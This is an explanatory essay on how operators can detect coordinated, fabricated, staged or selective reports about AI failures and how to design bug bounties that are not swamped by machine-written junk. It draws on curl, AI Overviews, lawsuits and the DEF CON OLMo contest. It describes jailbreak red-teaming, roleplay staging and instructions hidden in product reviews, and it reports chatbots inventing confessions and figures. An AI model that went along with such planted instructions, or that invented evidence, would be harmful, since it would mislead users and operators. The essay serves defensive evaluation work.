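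In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) review 125 papers and stress that protest movements and boycotts use coordination as much as disinformation campaigns do. Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to get content "incorrectly taken down", so a thousand people who jointly report a real violation have not broken its rule. Operators of AI reporting channels would do well to adopt the same definition, because they have to find out whether the reported failure happened, and evidence that the reporters know each other doesn't establish that either way.

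### Signs of coordination and how they mislead

The age of an account can mislead. An attacker can open new accounts in bulk, but a popular launch also brings in new accounts, and a person who sees a frightening answer on a friend's phone may open one just to report it. Old accounts can mislead too. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, which Meta believes someone was storing until they looked old enough to use in scams. The accounts did almost nothing, so software that watches for suspicious behaviour had little to detect. Meta found them partly through signs at registration and partly through their names, which a program had combined in ways a Hindi speaker would be unlikely to use. These checks would not have helped in Vietnam or China, where many accounts belonged to real people. The Chinese office kept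 its members' passwords in a spreadsheet so it could use their accounts when they were off work.

Copied wording is good evidence that complaints share a source, but the source may be an honest petition, or the operator's own form if it offers a fixed list of phrases. Honest complaints may also sound alike if people ask a chatbot to draft them. Varied wording is less reassuring than it used to be, because a language model can rewrite one false complaint a thousand times.

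A cluster of flags from one place or one hour could come from a single attacker, a university whose students share a few internet addresses, or the first country to receive an update. The operator can check its release records to help distinguish these cases, because only people who had the new version can have encountered a fault it introduced. A flag from an account still on the old version needs another explanation, such as an older fault. This test catches careless attackers but misses those who wait until everyone has the update.

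AI companies also have evidence that social networks lack, because a flag usually belongs to a conversation. People tend to encounter a real fault partway through different tasks, such as planning a diet or asking about a parent's prescription. An attacker in a hurry may instead produce hundreds of short conversations that lead straight to the flagged answer. A viral screenshot can create the same pattern, because thousands of curious people may type in the question it shows and honestly flag the result. Their flags are repeated evidence of one failure, but little evidence of how often other users encounter it. A patient attacker can also use a language model to invent varied conversations.

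Server logs are the strongest of these signs. They can confirm that the model gave the flagged answer, which version gave it and whether a filter was triggered, so a report with an invented answer will fail this check. The lack of a matching log is weaker evidence, because the operator may have deleted the log for privacy reasons, the user may have reached the model through another company's product, or the app may have displayed something other than what the model wrote. A matching log doesn't rule out a staged report, which also contains real output.

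Several weak signs together can seem conclusive when they are not. If one wave in 20 is a campaign, and each of three signs is five times as common in campaigns as in honest waves, then one sign raises the chance of a campaign from 5% to about 21%. All three would raise it to about 87% if they were independent. But an honest petition produces copied wording, a burst of flags and perhaps a shared location together, because its signers read the same post at the same time. The three signs are then closer to one piece of evidence, and the right figure is closer to 21%. An operator that treated them as independent would dismiss many of the best-organised honest complaints.

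### Checking twenty at random

Checking a sample of the complaints is more reliable. The operator groups them by alleged cause, such as "the model gives wrong insulin doses since Tuesday's update", then has people examine 20 chosen at random from the group. One-click flags may carry no text, in which case the operator has to group them using the flagged conversations.

If a share *g* of the group is genuine and the reviewers make no mistakes, the chance that all *n* complaints in the sample turn out false is

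(1 − *g*)^*n*

If 20% of the group were genuine (*g* = 20%) and *n* were 20, the chance that all 20 would fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A larger genuine share would make that chance even lower.

| Genuine share of the group | Chance that all 10 fail | Chance that all 20 fail | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about one in a million | practically zero |
| 20% | 11% | 1.2% | about 0.001% |
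| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

Twenty failures are therefore good evidence that the wave is not mostly genuine, but the group could still contain some genuine reports. If 5% were genuine, roughly the share of valid reports in Meta's software bug bounty, all 20 would fail more than a third of the time. The operator would have to check 90 reports to reduce that risk to 1%.

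The method is fast enough for an emergency. If a check takes ten minutes, five reviewers can finish 20 in 40 minutes. Checking all 5,000 flags from the faulty update would take over 800 hours of work. If the flags allege eight different causes, 20 checks for each makes 160, or about 27 hours of work.

These probabilities change if reviewers make mistakes. Many AI failures are intermittent, so a tester who tries a reported prompt a few times may never see the bad answer. If reviewers recognise only half the genuine complaints, a group that is 20% genuine will fail all 20 checks about 12% of the time instead of 1.2%. If reviewers wrongly pass 10% of false complaints, they will pass at least one of 20 in 88% of entirely false groups. A single pass is therefore only a reason for a second reviewer to look at that complaint closely. If the second reviewer confirms it, the failure deserves attention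 regardless of how many other complaints in the group were false.

Software has to draw the sample, because reviewers would probably prefer long, detailed complaints, and the Chinese officials had noticed that long complaints were more likely to succeed. It should pick accounts first and then one complaint from each, so that a single busy account cannot fill the sample. Limits on how many complaints an account can file help for the same reason.

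A group of complaints that is too broad, such as "bad medical advice", may hide a small real fault among complaints about something else. If the groups are too narrow, one fault is split across dozens of them and looks trivial in each. A language model can propose the groups, but a person should read a few complaints from each before the draw.

An attacker can also lower the share of genuine reports in the group being sampled. If 50 people have honestly reported the wrong insulin doses, adding 950 false complaints with the same alleged cause reduces the genuine share to 5%, and adding 4,950 reduces it to 1%. So when a sample fails, the operator should lower the group's priority without closing it, and should sample more reports if the claim is as serious as this one.

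Although these signs can mislead, the operator can use them to divide the complaints into groups before sampling. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 complaints come from new accounts and have similar wording, and only 10 of those are genuine, while 40 of the other 100 are genuine. If the operator draws 20 complaints at random from the smaller group, the chance that none is genuine is less than 1 in 20,000. The operator should also sample complaints from before the surge separately, because an attacker can't copy a real complaint until someone has made it. The operator still samples from every group, so it doesn't exclude anyone for having a new account or signing a petition. If it has guessed wrong about the signs, it has wasted 20 checks.

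To test for a widespread fault without any influence from flags, the operator can draw conversations at random from everything the new version has handled, flagged or not, and look for the alleged failure, as far as its privacy rules allow. If the failure occurs in 2% of conversations, a sample of 300 would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Running the same test on the old version would show whether the update caused the failure. If neither sample contains it, 5,000 flags about it look very odd, unless the fault is confined to a subject that few people raise. In that case the operator has to draw the 300 from conversations on that subject.

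## Detecting fabricated and staged incident reports

Sampling leaves reviewers with individual complaints, and they have to work out whether each one is true. Take a report that a pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to swallow twice the safe dose of a painkiller. It could mislead in four ways:

- It is *fabricated* if the chatbot never gave that answer. The reporter edited a screenshot, changing one tablet to two.
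- It is *staged* if the reporter first told the chatbot to play a reckless doctor in a comedy, then left that instruction out of the report.
- It is *selective* if the reporter asked the question 100 times, got 99 safe answers and sent only the other one.
- It is *mistaken* if the reporter honestly misread the answer, for instance by taking the maximum for a whole day as a single dose.

The pharmacy can test each version by looking up the conversation in its own records.

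| Kind of report | Is the reported answer in the log? | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | No, or in different words | Comparing the report with the log |
| Staged | Yes | The earlier turns and the user's settings |
| Selective | Yes | The same user's other attempts |
| Mistaken | Yes | Reading the whole answer |

A reviewer who stops once the answer turns up in the log will catch only the fabricated report.

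Whether a report is staged or mistaken can depend on what the reporter remembered. A customer who set the chatbot to answer like a comic villain months ago and forgot will send an honest report that omits the setting, just as a staged report would. Reviewers should ask about missing context before they accuse anyone.

Mistaken reports can also come from tools. *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025) includes an example from Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several Python projects. Someone reported the urllib3 library because a scanner had flagged it for using SSLv2, an insecure old protocol, but the flagged code was there to disable SSLv2.

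### The faked search answers of May 2024

The best-known fabricated reports about an AI system appeared after Google launched AI Overviews, machine-written answers at the top of its search results, across the United States in May 2024. Users posted screenshots of bad answers and tried to outdo each other. One image appeared to show Google suggesting suicide as a remedy for depression. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) first described it as a Google result, then carried a correction on 24 May after a company spokeswoman said the answer was fake and had never appeared.

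In *AI Overviews*, Google reports "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. The account gives no count and does not explain how Google identified them.

Other answers that looked just as absurd were real, and a reviewer who rejected screenshots for looking absurd would have missed them. Google admitted that its system had recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza and had used a satirical article to answer a question about how many rocks to eat. A year later, AI Overviews wrongly answered that it was not 2025. Particle's *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* (2025) reports that Google confirmed the error and fixed it on 29 May 2025.

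One answer was genuine but easy to misread. According to The New York Times, its bold text told people to clean their washing machines with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which can produce chlorine gas when combined, while smaller text told them to use one and then the other. A screenshot of the bold text alone would exaggerate the mistake, but the layout was itself a hazard because many people read only the bold text.

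Google advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. This is a weak test because Google was removing and restricting answers at the time, so a real answer could have disappeared before someone checked. Google's spokeswoman had also grouped together examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", and those Google couldn't reproduce may well have included genuine failures.

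The newspaper's correction relies on Google's claim that the screenshot was fake. Only Google had the records, so no outsider could check the claim, and Google also had the most to gain from making it. Nothing suggests that Google was wrong in this case.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response to the real errors. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) found that only one of the six queries Google had used to demonstrate its A.I. search feature still produced an overview. The real errors may fully explain the rollback, or the fake reports may have added to the pressure for it.

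### A machine-written report to curl

Forging a screenshot takes some effort and yields a single image, but a language model can produce an entire technical dossier. The clearest example comes from ordinary software. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a HackerOne report to curl dated 4 May 2025 and numbered H1 3125832, described a serious flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It claimed that a malicious server could crash curl, and perhaps run its own code on the victim's machine, by making two streams of data depend on each other.

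The report had everything a busy reviewer might look for. It named the affected version of curl and included a patch for the server software, an attack program, and the commands to launch it. It also had debugger output showing a crash in a named function, a rule for detecting the attack, and a risk rating of "high".

Harry Sintonen, a security researcher, explained that the report's patch applied to code that did not exist, so nobody could follow the steps. The report also named functions that did not exist. When challenged, the reporter referred to older or newer versions of the components and cited invented commit hashes, the codes that identify particular versions. Another clue is that one of the hashes in the patch is 1a2b3c4, whereas hashes normally look random.

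According to Gooding, the reporter closed the report as "not applicable", which avoided any loss of reputation on HackerOne, and the curl project then published the report.

An organisation without an HTTP/3 specialist would have had trouble spotting these problems. It could have found the crash output convincing without knowing that the function did not exist. Sintonen took the account's HackerOne history as a sign that other organisations had paid for similar reports, and thought they did so because a bounty costs less than an expert's time. That is his inference, though Gooding also writes that the account appears to have received payouts.

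A forger could invent specific details for an AI incident, such as a transcript with a model version, a time and a conversation number. The developer could search its logs for the number and find nothing. A state emergency office or a volunteer-run incident database has no such logs, so the invented number would look like corroboration.

For recipients like these, a precise question is often the easiest test. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes an earlier report of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Stenberg asked where and how the overflow would happen, received several rounds of invented answers, and closed the report that same afternoon. For an AI incident, the recipient might ask what the user typed immediately before the harmful answer, or which app they were using.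 A detailed reply that contradicts the first account is grounds for suspicion, but a vague one proves little, because an honest reporter may not remember.

The style of a report has become a poor guide to whether it is fabricated. In *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, Stenberg (bagder) listed 36 junk reports he considered machine-written, including H1 3125832. In May 2025 he said that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help, and began asking reporters whether they had used it. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use. By April 2026, after curl had closed its bounty, *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) described almost every incoming report as AI-assisted and most of them as very good. An operator that rejected reports for sounding machine-written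 would now reject many good ones.

### Real output that may not mean what it seems to

Staged reports are the hardest to detect because the operator can find the reported answer word for word in its log and still not know whether an ordinary user would ever see it. The closest public example is a lawsuit in which the company alleges similar staging, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him that year, including invented criminal convictions. Google does not contend that the statements are true. In a court filing quoted by Dataconomy (2025), it blames his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objects that he has not given the exact prompts. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain,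 2025) quotes his lawyer calling Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

Without the prompts, it is hard to judge what the output shows. If Starbuck asked a plain question about himself, an employer looking him up could have received the same false answer. If he steered the model towards it, the output shows only that a determined user can obtain such statements. Developer tools make this even harder, since they usually let a user change a model's standing instructions, and the answer alone doesn't reveal the change.

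In July 2026, the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). At that stage, a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, so she would not assume that manipulative prompts had produced the outputs. The ruling did not decide whether Google's products behaved as Starbuck describes. Adams contrasted the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI only after both sides had gathered evidence about what the reader saw, including on-screen warnings.

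Starbuck's complaint also relies on the chatbot's supposed admissions that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another such answer, in which Gemini describes its "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he had called untruthful. Adams let the admissions stand because they could conceivably be accurate.

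Safety reviewers should give a chatbot's confession almost no weight. A chatbot normally can't consult its maker's usage records, and leading questions can easily produce a confession. A figure such as 2,843,917 looks like it came from a database, but a model can make it up as easily as a round number.

At least one public record already presents the allegation as fact. The OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) opens with a machine-written summary saying the lawsuit went ahead "after its Bard AI chatbot generated and disseminated false and damaging statements", including accusations of sexual assault. The word "allegedly" appears only further down. The summary also seems to name the wrong product. In the court's account, the sexual assault accusations Starbuck is suing over date from August 2025 onwards, eighteen months after Google merged Bard into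 Gemini. Claims Journal (2026) also linked them to Bard, but called them alleged.

An incident database could prevent much of this by adding fields for who has confirmed the output and whether the operator disputes it. An entry for the Starbuck case would then show that a court had allowed the claim to proceed and that nobody had yet established how the answers came about.

### One failure out of how many?

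A selective report misleads readers about how often a system fails. If a model fails in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A crowd can produce the same effect without any dishonesty. If 10,000 people each ask a question once and the system gets it wrong one time in a thousand, about ten will have a screenshot worth posting, and the other 9,990 will probably post nothing.

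The successes a report omits matter if it claims that the failure is common, but much less if a single failure could cost someone their life. A lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, depends partly on this difference. OpenAI says his family's complaint "included selective portions of his chats that require more context", and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder reports that its lawyers also say he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family and their lawyer dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite safety concerns.

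Lawyers quote selectively in any complaint, and OpenAI's count of 100 warnings is also selective. A chat history can contain a hundred good answers and one terrible one, so the count doesn't show that the answers the family objects to were harmless. The public can't evaluate the transcripts while they remain sealed.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference in which 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not report selectively. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. The paper doesn't say whether those participants were dishonest or careless, but reviewers need to check reports against the record to catch either problem.

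A developer could offer testers a similar workspace that records everything. Ordinary users would get little from it, because they don't know in advance which conversation will go wrong.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The table below lists kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest for a reporter to fake. The order comes from reasoning about how people produce each kind, since there seem to be no measurements of how often anyone forges it.

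| Evidence | What a forger has to do | What it proves if genuine | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retold account | Write it | That someone remembers a failure | Exact wording, prompt and settings |
| Screenshot | Alter an image or a page | What the screen displayed | Anything outside the frame, including earlier turns |
| Exported conversation | Edit a file | The full wording of the conversation | Custom instructions, memory, other attempts |
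| Shared conversation link | Break into the operator's service or imitate its site | That the service holds this conversation | Custom instructions, memory, other attempts |
| Operator's own log | Break into the operator's systems | What the user sent and what the model answered | Deleted records, activity in other companies' products, what happened to the user afterwards |

Custom instructions are standing preferences that a user writes once, such as "always answer in character". Memory consists of notes that the product keeps from earlier conversations. The product adds both to the text the model receives, so they can change an answer without appearing in the conversation. A staged report could therefore include a complete, authentic transcript and still hide what influenced the answer. Reviewers also need the custom instructions and memory, which even an operator's log will lack if the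 operator records only the messages.

People tend to trust screenshots more than they should. Someone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and then take a screenshot. Software that looks for edited pixels will find none, because nobody edited the image.

An exported file usually contains more than a shared link but is easier to fake, because the reporter can change it in any text editor. The operator could fix this by adding a digital signature, a code that no longer matches once anyone alters the file. A genuine shared link opens on the operator's site, so reviewers should check that the address belongs to the operator.

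The log is the operator's best evidence, but people outside the company have to rely on its account of what the log contains. Even litigants struggle to get access. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that newspapers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT logs so their experts could work out how often users ask about news, and that OpenAI objected to the scale of the request. The editors of an incident database have no legal power to demand logs, so a shared link is often the best evidence they can get. Developers could help by agreeing to confirm, with the user's permission, whether a particular conversation took place.

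### When a contrived prompt still matters

Companies often respond to an embarrassing report by saying that the prompt was contrived. Google complained of "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and noted that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. This is a fair reply to any claim that searchers were routinely told to eat rocks, but the question still exposed a real weakness in the system, which treated jokes as fact. The same weakness produced the glue advice, which answered a question people do ask, why cheese slides off pizza. Google later limited the use of satire and user-written content in its answers.

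The objection is even weaker for a filter meant to stop deliberate misuse, because attackers contrive their prompts too. Most of the DEF CON reports were attempts to get around OLMo's safeguards. While reviewing reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that they had set up the model's filter, WildGuard, more permissively than they had realized. When the filter detected a harmful request, it passed OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, which left OLMo more open to jailbreaks. A team that had dismissed contrived prompts on principle might have missed this fault.

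A single contrived prompt is still weak evidence. The DEF CON reviewers most often rejected reports for giving one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the reviewers rejected the individual jailbreaks he first sent. After several discussions with them, he produced broader demonstrations that they accepted.

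Reviewers can judge how much a contrived failure matters by asking who would have to set up the conditions for it. A pharmacy chatbot that gives reckless advice only after customers tell it to play a reckless doctor puts them in little danger. If the chatbot also reads product reviews and follows the same instruction when it is hidden in one, a stranger could endanger every customer. When the request is for something like help building a weapon, the person who sets up the conditions is the one the filter has to stop, so elaborate preparation doesn't excuse the failure.

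A reporter who discloses the conditions has not staged anything, however odd the prompt. Besides the usual details of the product and the failure, the reporting form should therefore ask for:

- the whole conversation from its first message, with any files or web pages the model read;
- any custom instructions, and whether memory was on;
- the settings of any developer tool;
- the number of attempts behind any figure for how often the failure appears.

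An experienced tester can answer these questions in a few minutes. Someone who wants to hide the conditions has to either reveal them or make a specific false statement that the operator can check against its log. Many ordinary users won't know whether memory was on, and some won't want to hand over a whole conversation about their health, so the form needs a "don't know" option and a box that gives the operator permission to look up the settings for that one conversation.

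## Paying for reports without attracting bounty farming

A careful form makes a misleading report easier to catch, but someone still has to read every report, and a cash reward gives people a reason to send many. For a bounty farmer, the expected gain from one report is

*pB* − *c*

where *p* is the chance of payment, *B* is the bounty and *c* is the cost of filing. With a 5% chance of winning $500 and a filing cost of $1, the farmer gains $24 per report on average, while the operator reviews 20 reports for each one it pays. The hundredth report is worth as much to the farmer as the first, so there is no natural point at which to stop.

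| Cost of filing | Bounty | Chance of payment | Farmer's gain per report | Reports reviewed per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $500 | 5% | −$175 | 20 |
| $1 | $500 | 5% | $24 | 20 |
| $1 | $50 | 5% | $1.50 | 20 |
| $1 | $25,000 | 0.1% | $24 | 1,000 |

The $200 in the first row stands for roughly a day's skilled work. Bugcrowd explains that writing a convincing vulnerability report used to require understanding the code, reproducing the problem, building a demonstration and describing the impact. A language model can now produce a report that looks the same for the price of a few tokens, but an expert still needs as long as before to check it.

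The last row shows the danger of a large prize. The farmer earns the same $24 as in the second row, but the operator has to review fifty times as many reports for each payment.

Cutting the bounty drives away honest testers before it deters farmers. Suppose an honest tester spends ten hours on a report, values her time at $50 an hour and has a 60% chance of being paid. She needs a bounty of at least $833 to break even. A farmer who spends $1 on each report breaks even on the same bounty if one report in 833 succeeds. If 5% of the farmer's reports succeeded, the operator would have to cut the bounty below $20 to make farming unprofitable.

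Lowering the farmer's chance of payment, or making a passable report harder to produce, is therefore more promising. Operators do the opposite when they pay doubtful claims to save an expert's time, as Harry Sintonen suspected some had done with reports like the HTTP/3 one to curl.

### curl before and after it stopped paying

The curl project launched its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. Stenberg wrote in a post that in its first six years the program received 520 reports, of which 78 identified real vulnerabilities and another 104 identified ordinary bugs. That is a 15% confirmation rate for vulnerabilities, but the rate was already falling, and for 2025 it was below 5%.

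In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that each security report to curl occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

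Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, January 16, 2026*, counted seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. Payments ended on 31 January 2026, after over $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, but the comparison he published is inconclusive. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to curl had risen steeply over the previous four quarters, while reports to other open-source programmes that also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly. Money alone can't explain the difference, and Stenberg left the exact reason open.

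| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Bounty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 520 in six years, to spring 2025 | about 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | about two a week in the first half, then rising | below 5% | Yes |
| February 2026 | fewer than before | no figure | No |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
| May 2026 | more than one a day | no figure | No |

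Ending the bounty seemed to work at first. In late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the bounty ended, and he wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new channel. Some junk reports had already arrived there by 12 February. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and the volume of reports soon passed its old level.

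This time, most of the reports were good. The lack of a bounty may have kept some farmers away, but it can't explain why people began to send so many true findings. Better AI tools are probably the reason. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, but it suggests that the trend wasn't caused by payment rules, since those projects hadn't all changed theirs in the same month.

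By the autumn, Stenberg described junk reports as "practically gone", but he was still overwhelmed. The maintainers had closed the channel for all of July to recover, and from 26 October they asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public so that outsiders could help. In November, at curl's request, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one came with a recommended patch that would have introduced the reported flaw. Nobody stood to earn a bounty from the batch, which shows that claims can be exaggerated even without one.

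curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to that point, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Had it still been paying the old average, the bill would have been around $93,000 for one year. Funders of bounties seem to have noticed the change too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions that spring. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reports that 80% of its money had gone to finding flaws and only 20% to fixing them. If finding flaws has become cheap, a programme that mostly pays for finding them spends its money in the wrong place.

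The unpaid channel also brought in a report of curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. An Anthropic employee submitted it in September. The bug could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. An AI company has its own reasons to look for such bugs, including publicity for its tools, so this case is weak evidence about whether independent testers will keep working without pay. Stenberg had expected to lose some skilled professionals when he stopped paying for reports, and there is no count of how many left.

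### Sincere reporters and hidden motives

In March 2026, Bugcrowd's report queues grew by 334% in three weeks, even excluding legitimate reports from people working in the traditional way. Most of the new reports were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

Bugcrowd traced the surge to several kinds of sender. Some were beginners who had set an AI agent to work and hadn't checked its results. Others ran automated pipelines that repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Security firms that appeared to be training their own AI systems also sent thin reports from many accounts. Bugcrowd believes they used its verdicts to train those systems to tell valid findings from invalid ones.

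For a firm like that, the sum is *pB* + *v* − *c*, where *v* is the value of a verdict. Abolishing the bounty removes *B* but leaves *v*. The operator could give bulk senders shorter explanations, from which a machine would learn less. Honest beginners need the full explanations, so shortening them for everyone would be a mistake.

Many senders mean well. In 2025 Stenberg thought that a lot of curl's reporters sincerely believed they were helping, and he blamed the marketing of AI tools for misleading them. By January 2026 he suspected many of bad faith, because they argued at length for their findings but rarely helped to fix anything. His team had to examine the code whatever the sender's motive, and a worthless report from a hopeful student takes as long to review as one from a bounty farmer.

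A sincere reporter may improve after a clear explanation, while a farmer will change the template or open another account. An operator therefore needs a response to worthless reports that doesn't depend on guessing motives. It can close the report, give the reason in a sentence and save penalties for a repeated pattern. Bugcrowd roughly follows this approach. It bans accounts it identifies as farming, but an account with ten invalid reports in a row first gets a review. When curl ended its bounty, by contrast, it promised to go on banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent AI slop. That may suit a software project with thick-skinned contributors, but in a channel where people report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a relative, it would frighten off some who had misunderstood what they saw.

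Stricter instructions alone did not keep the bounty running at Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files. Its policy of 13 April 2026 offered up to $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters had to reproduce the problem themselves and prove it with screenshots, and Nextcloud warned that it would close low-effort AI reports as spam and deduct reputation points. Nine days later, it announced that it had "temporarily suspended" payments because of the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It has offered public credit instead, and hopes to pay again once it finds a reliable filter. Screenshots are easy to fake, which may partly explain why requiring them did so little.

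The OECD's AI incident monitor has since listed the flood of fake bug reports under the title *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

### Fifty dollars for a jailbreak

All of this evidence comes from ordinary software. The closest AI case is the OLMo contest at DEF CON, for which McGregor and colleagues paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had for prizes.

The organisers gave participants little direction at first. A short rubric covered whether a failure was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's published documentation. Most participants were used to breaking into computers, where one working exploit is enough, so they sent single examples, which the reviewers kept rejecting.

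During the first day, the reviewers introduced two levels of payment: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. The small prize kept people interested, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect it. If all 200 reports had earned $50, they would have used up the entire prize pool. By the end of the day, the reviewers had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, so a jailbreak had to demonstrate a systematic failure to earn anything.

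These jailbreaks were genuine, which makes the problem harder than the one at curl. A program like curl contains a limited number of vulnerabilities, so an unskilled farmer usually fails. A language model can be jailbroken with countless slightly different prompts, and someone who has found one that works can often produce more by rewording it. If nine out of ten such variants earned $50 and each cost $1 to file, the farmer would make $44 per report on average. Better checking doesn't help because the reports are true, so the operator has to change what it pays for.

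The small payments did achieve something. The security engineer whose first jailbreaks the reviewers had turned down could earn $50 awards for them, until the change at the end of the first day frustrated him again. The broader demonstrations he built next won him two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He received $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. The $350 he received beyond the prizes and bonus would correspond to seven $50 awards.

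McGregor and colleagues believe that one participant would have given up without the early $50 payments, and that he needed the stricter rule to push him towards better work. This is the organisers' judgement of one man, and nobody can know what he would have done otherwise. He was also in the same room as the reviewers. An online bounty with thousands of participants couldn't give each one several conversations, so payments might be less effective there.

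Another participant, with a background in policy research, ignored the filter and read the documentation, which implied that OLMo was fit for every common use. That would include legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes made it up, and the organisers changed the documentation to rule out that use. The rewards had drawn most people towards jailbreaks, and a bounty that paid only for jailbreaks would have missed this report.

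The reviewers treated each report as a small scientific paper. To save effort, they started with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage. Even so, McGregor and colleagues recommend that a commercial programme also use a reputation system, partly to reduce the reviewers' workload. They also recommend showing participants examples of accepted reports, because many had struggled to understand what the reviewers wanted. Providing examples takes little effort, but a bounty farmer can give them to a language model as templates.

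### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

The two developers' current bounties set narrower terms than the DEF CON contest did on its first day.

OpenAI's safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents, pays at most $7,500. SecurityWeek reports that to earn the maximum, a submission must describe a severe problem that recurs consistently and give clear steps for fixing it. OpenAI makes the final decision on whether to pay and how much.

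The rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* also require a design or implementation problem in a current product that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm. The requirement to propose a fix probably keeps out few farmers, since they can have a language model add recommendations to any report. Proposing a fix may be harder for an honest tester, who cannot see how OpenAI's filters work. Requiring the failure to recur is a better obstacle to farming because OpenAI can test whether it does.

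Anthropic's model safety bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that reliably get forbidden answers to any question. A qualifying technique must get past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic trains from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic also wants the programme to be the one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. An earlier round, on filters Anthropic had not yet released, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

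With a $25,000 prize, a farmer who spends $1 per report needs to succeed only once in 25,000 attempts to break even. The rule therefore works only if a false claim has practically no chance of winning. That is possible here because an automated test can check whether a technique claimed to work on every question works on new ones the reporter has never seen. A farmer's fifty variants of one narrow trick would all fail that test.

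Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge used a similar idea. It offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a single jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. Two had passed all eight levels with several jailbreaks, one with a universal jailbreak, and one with a nearly universal one.

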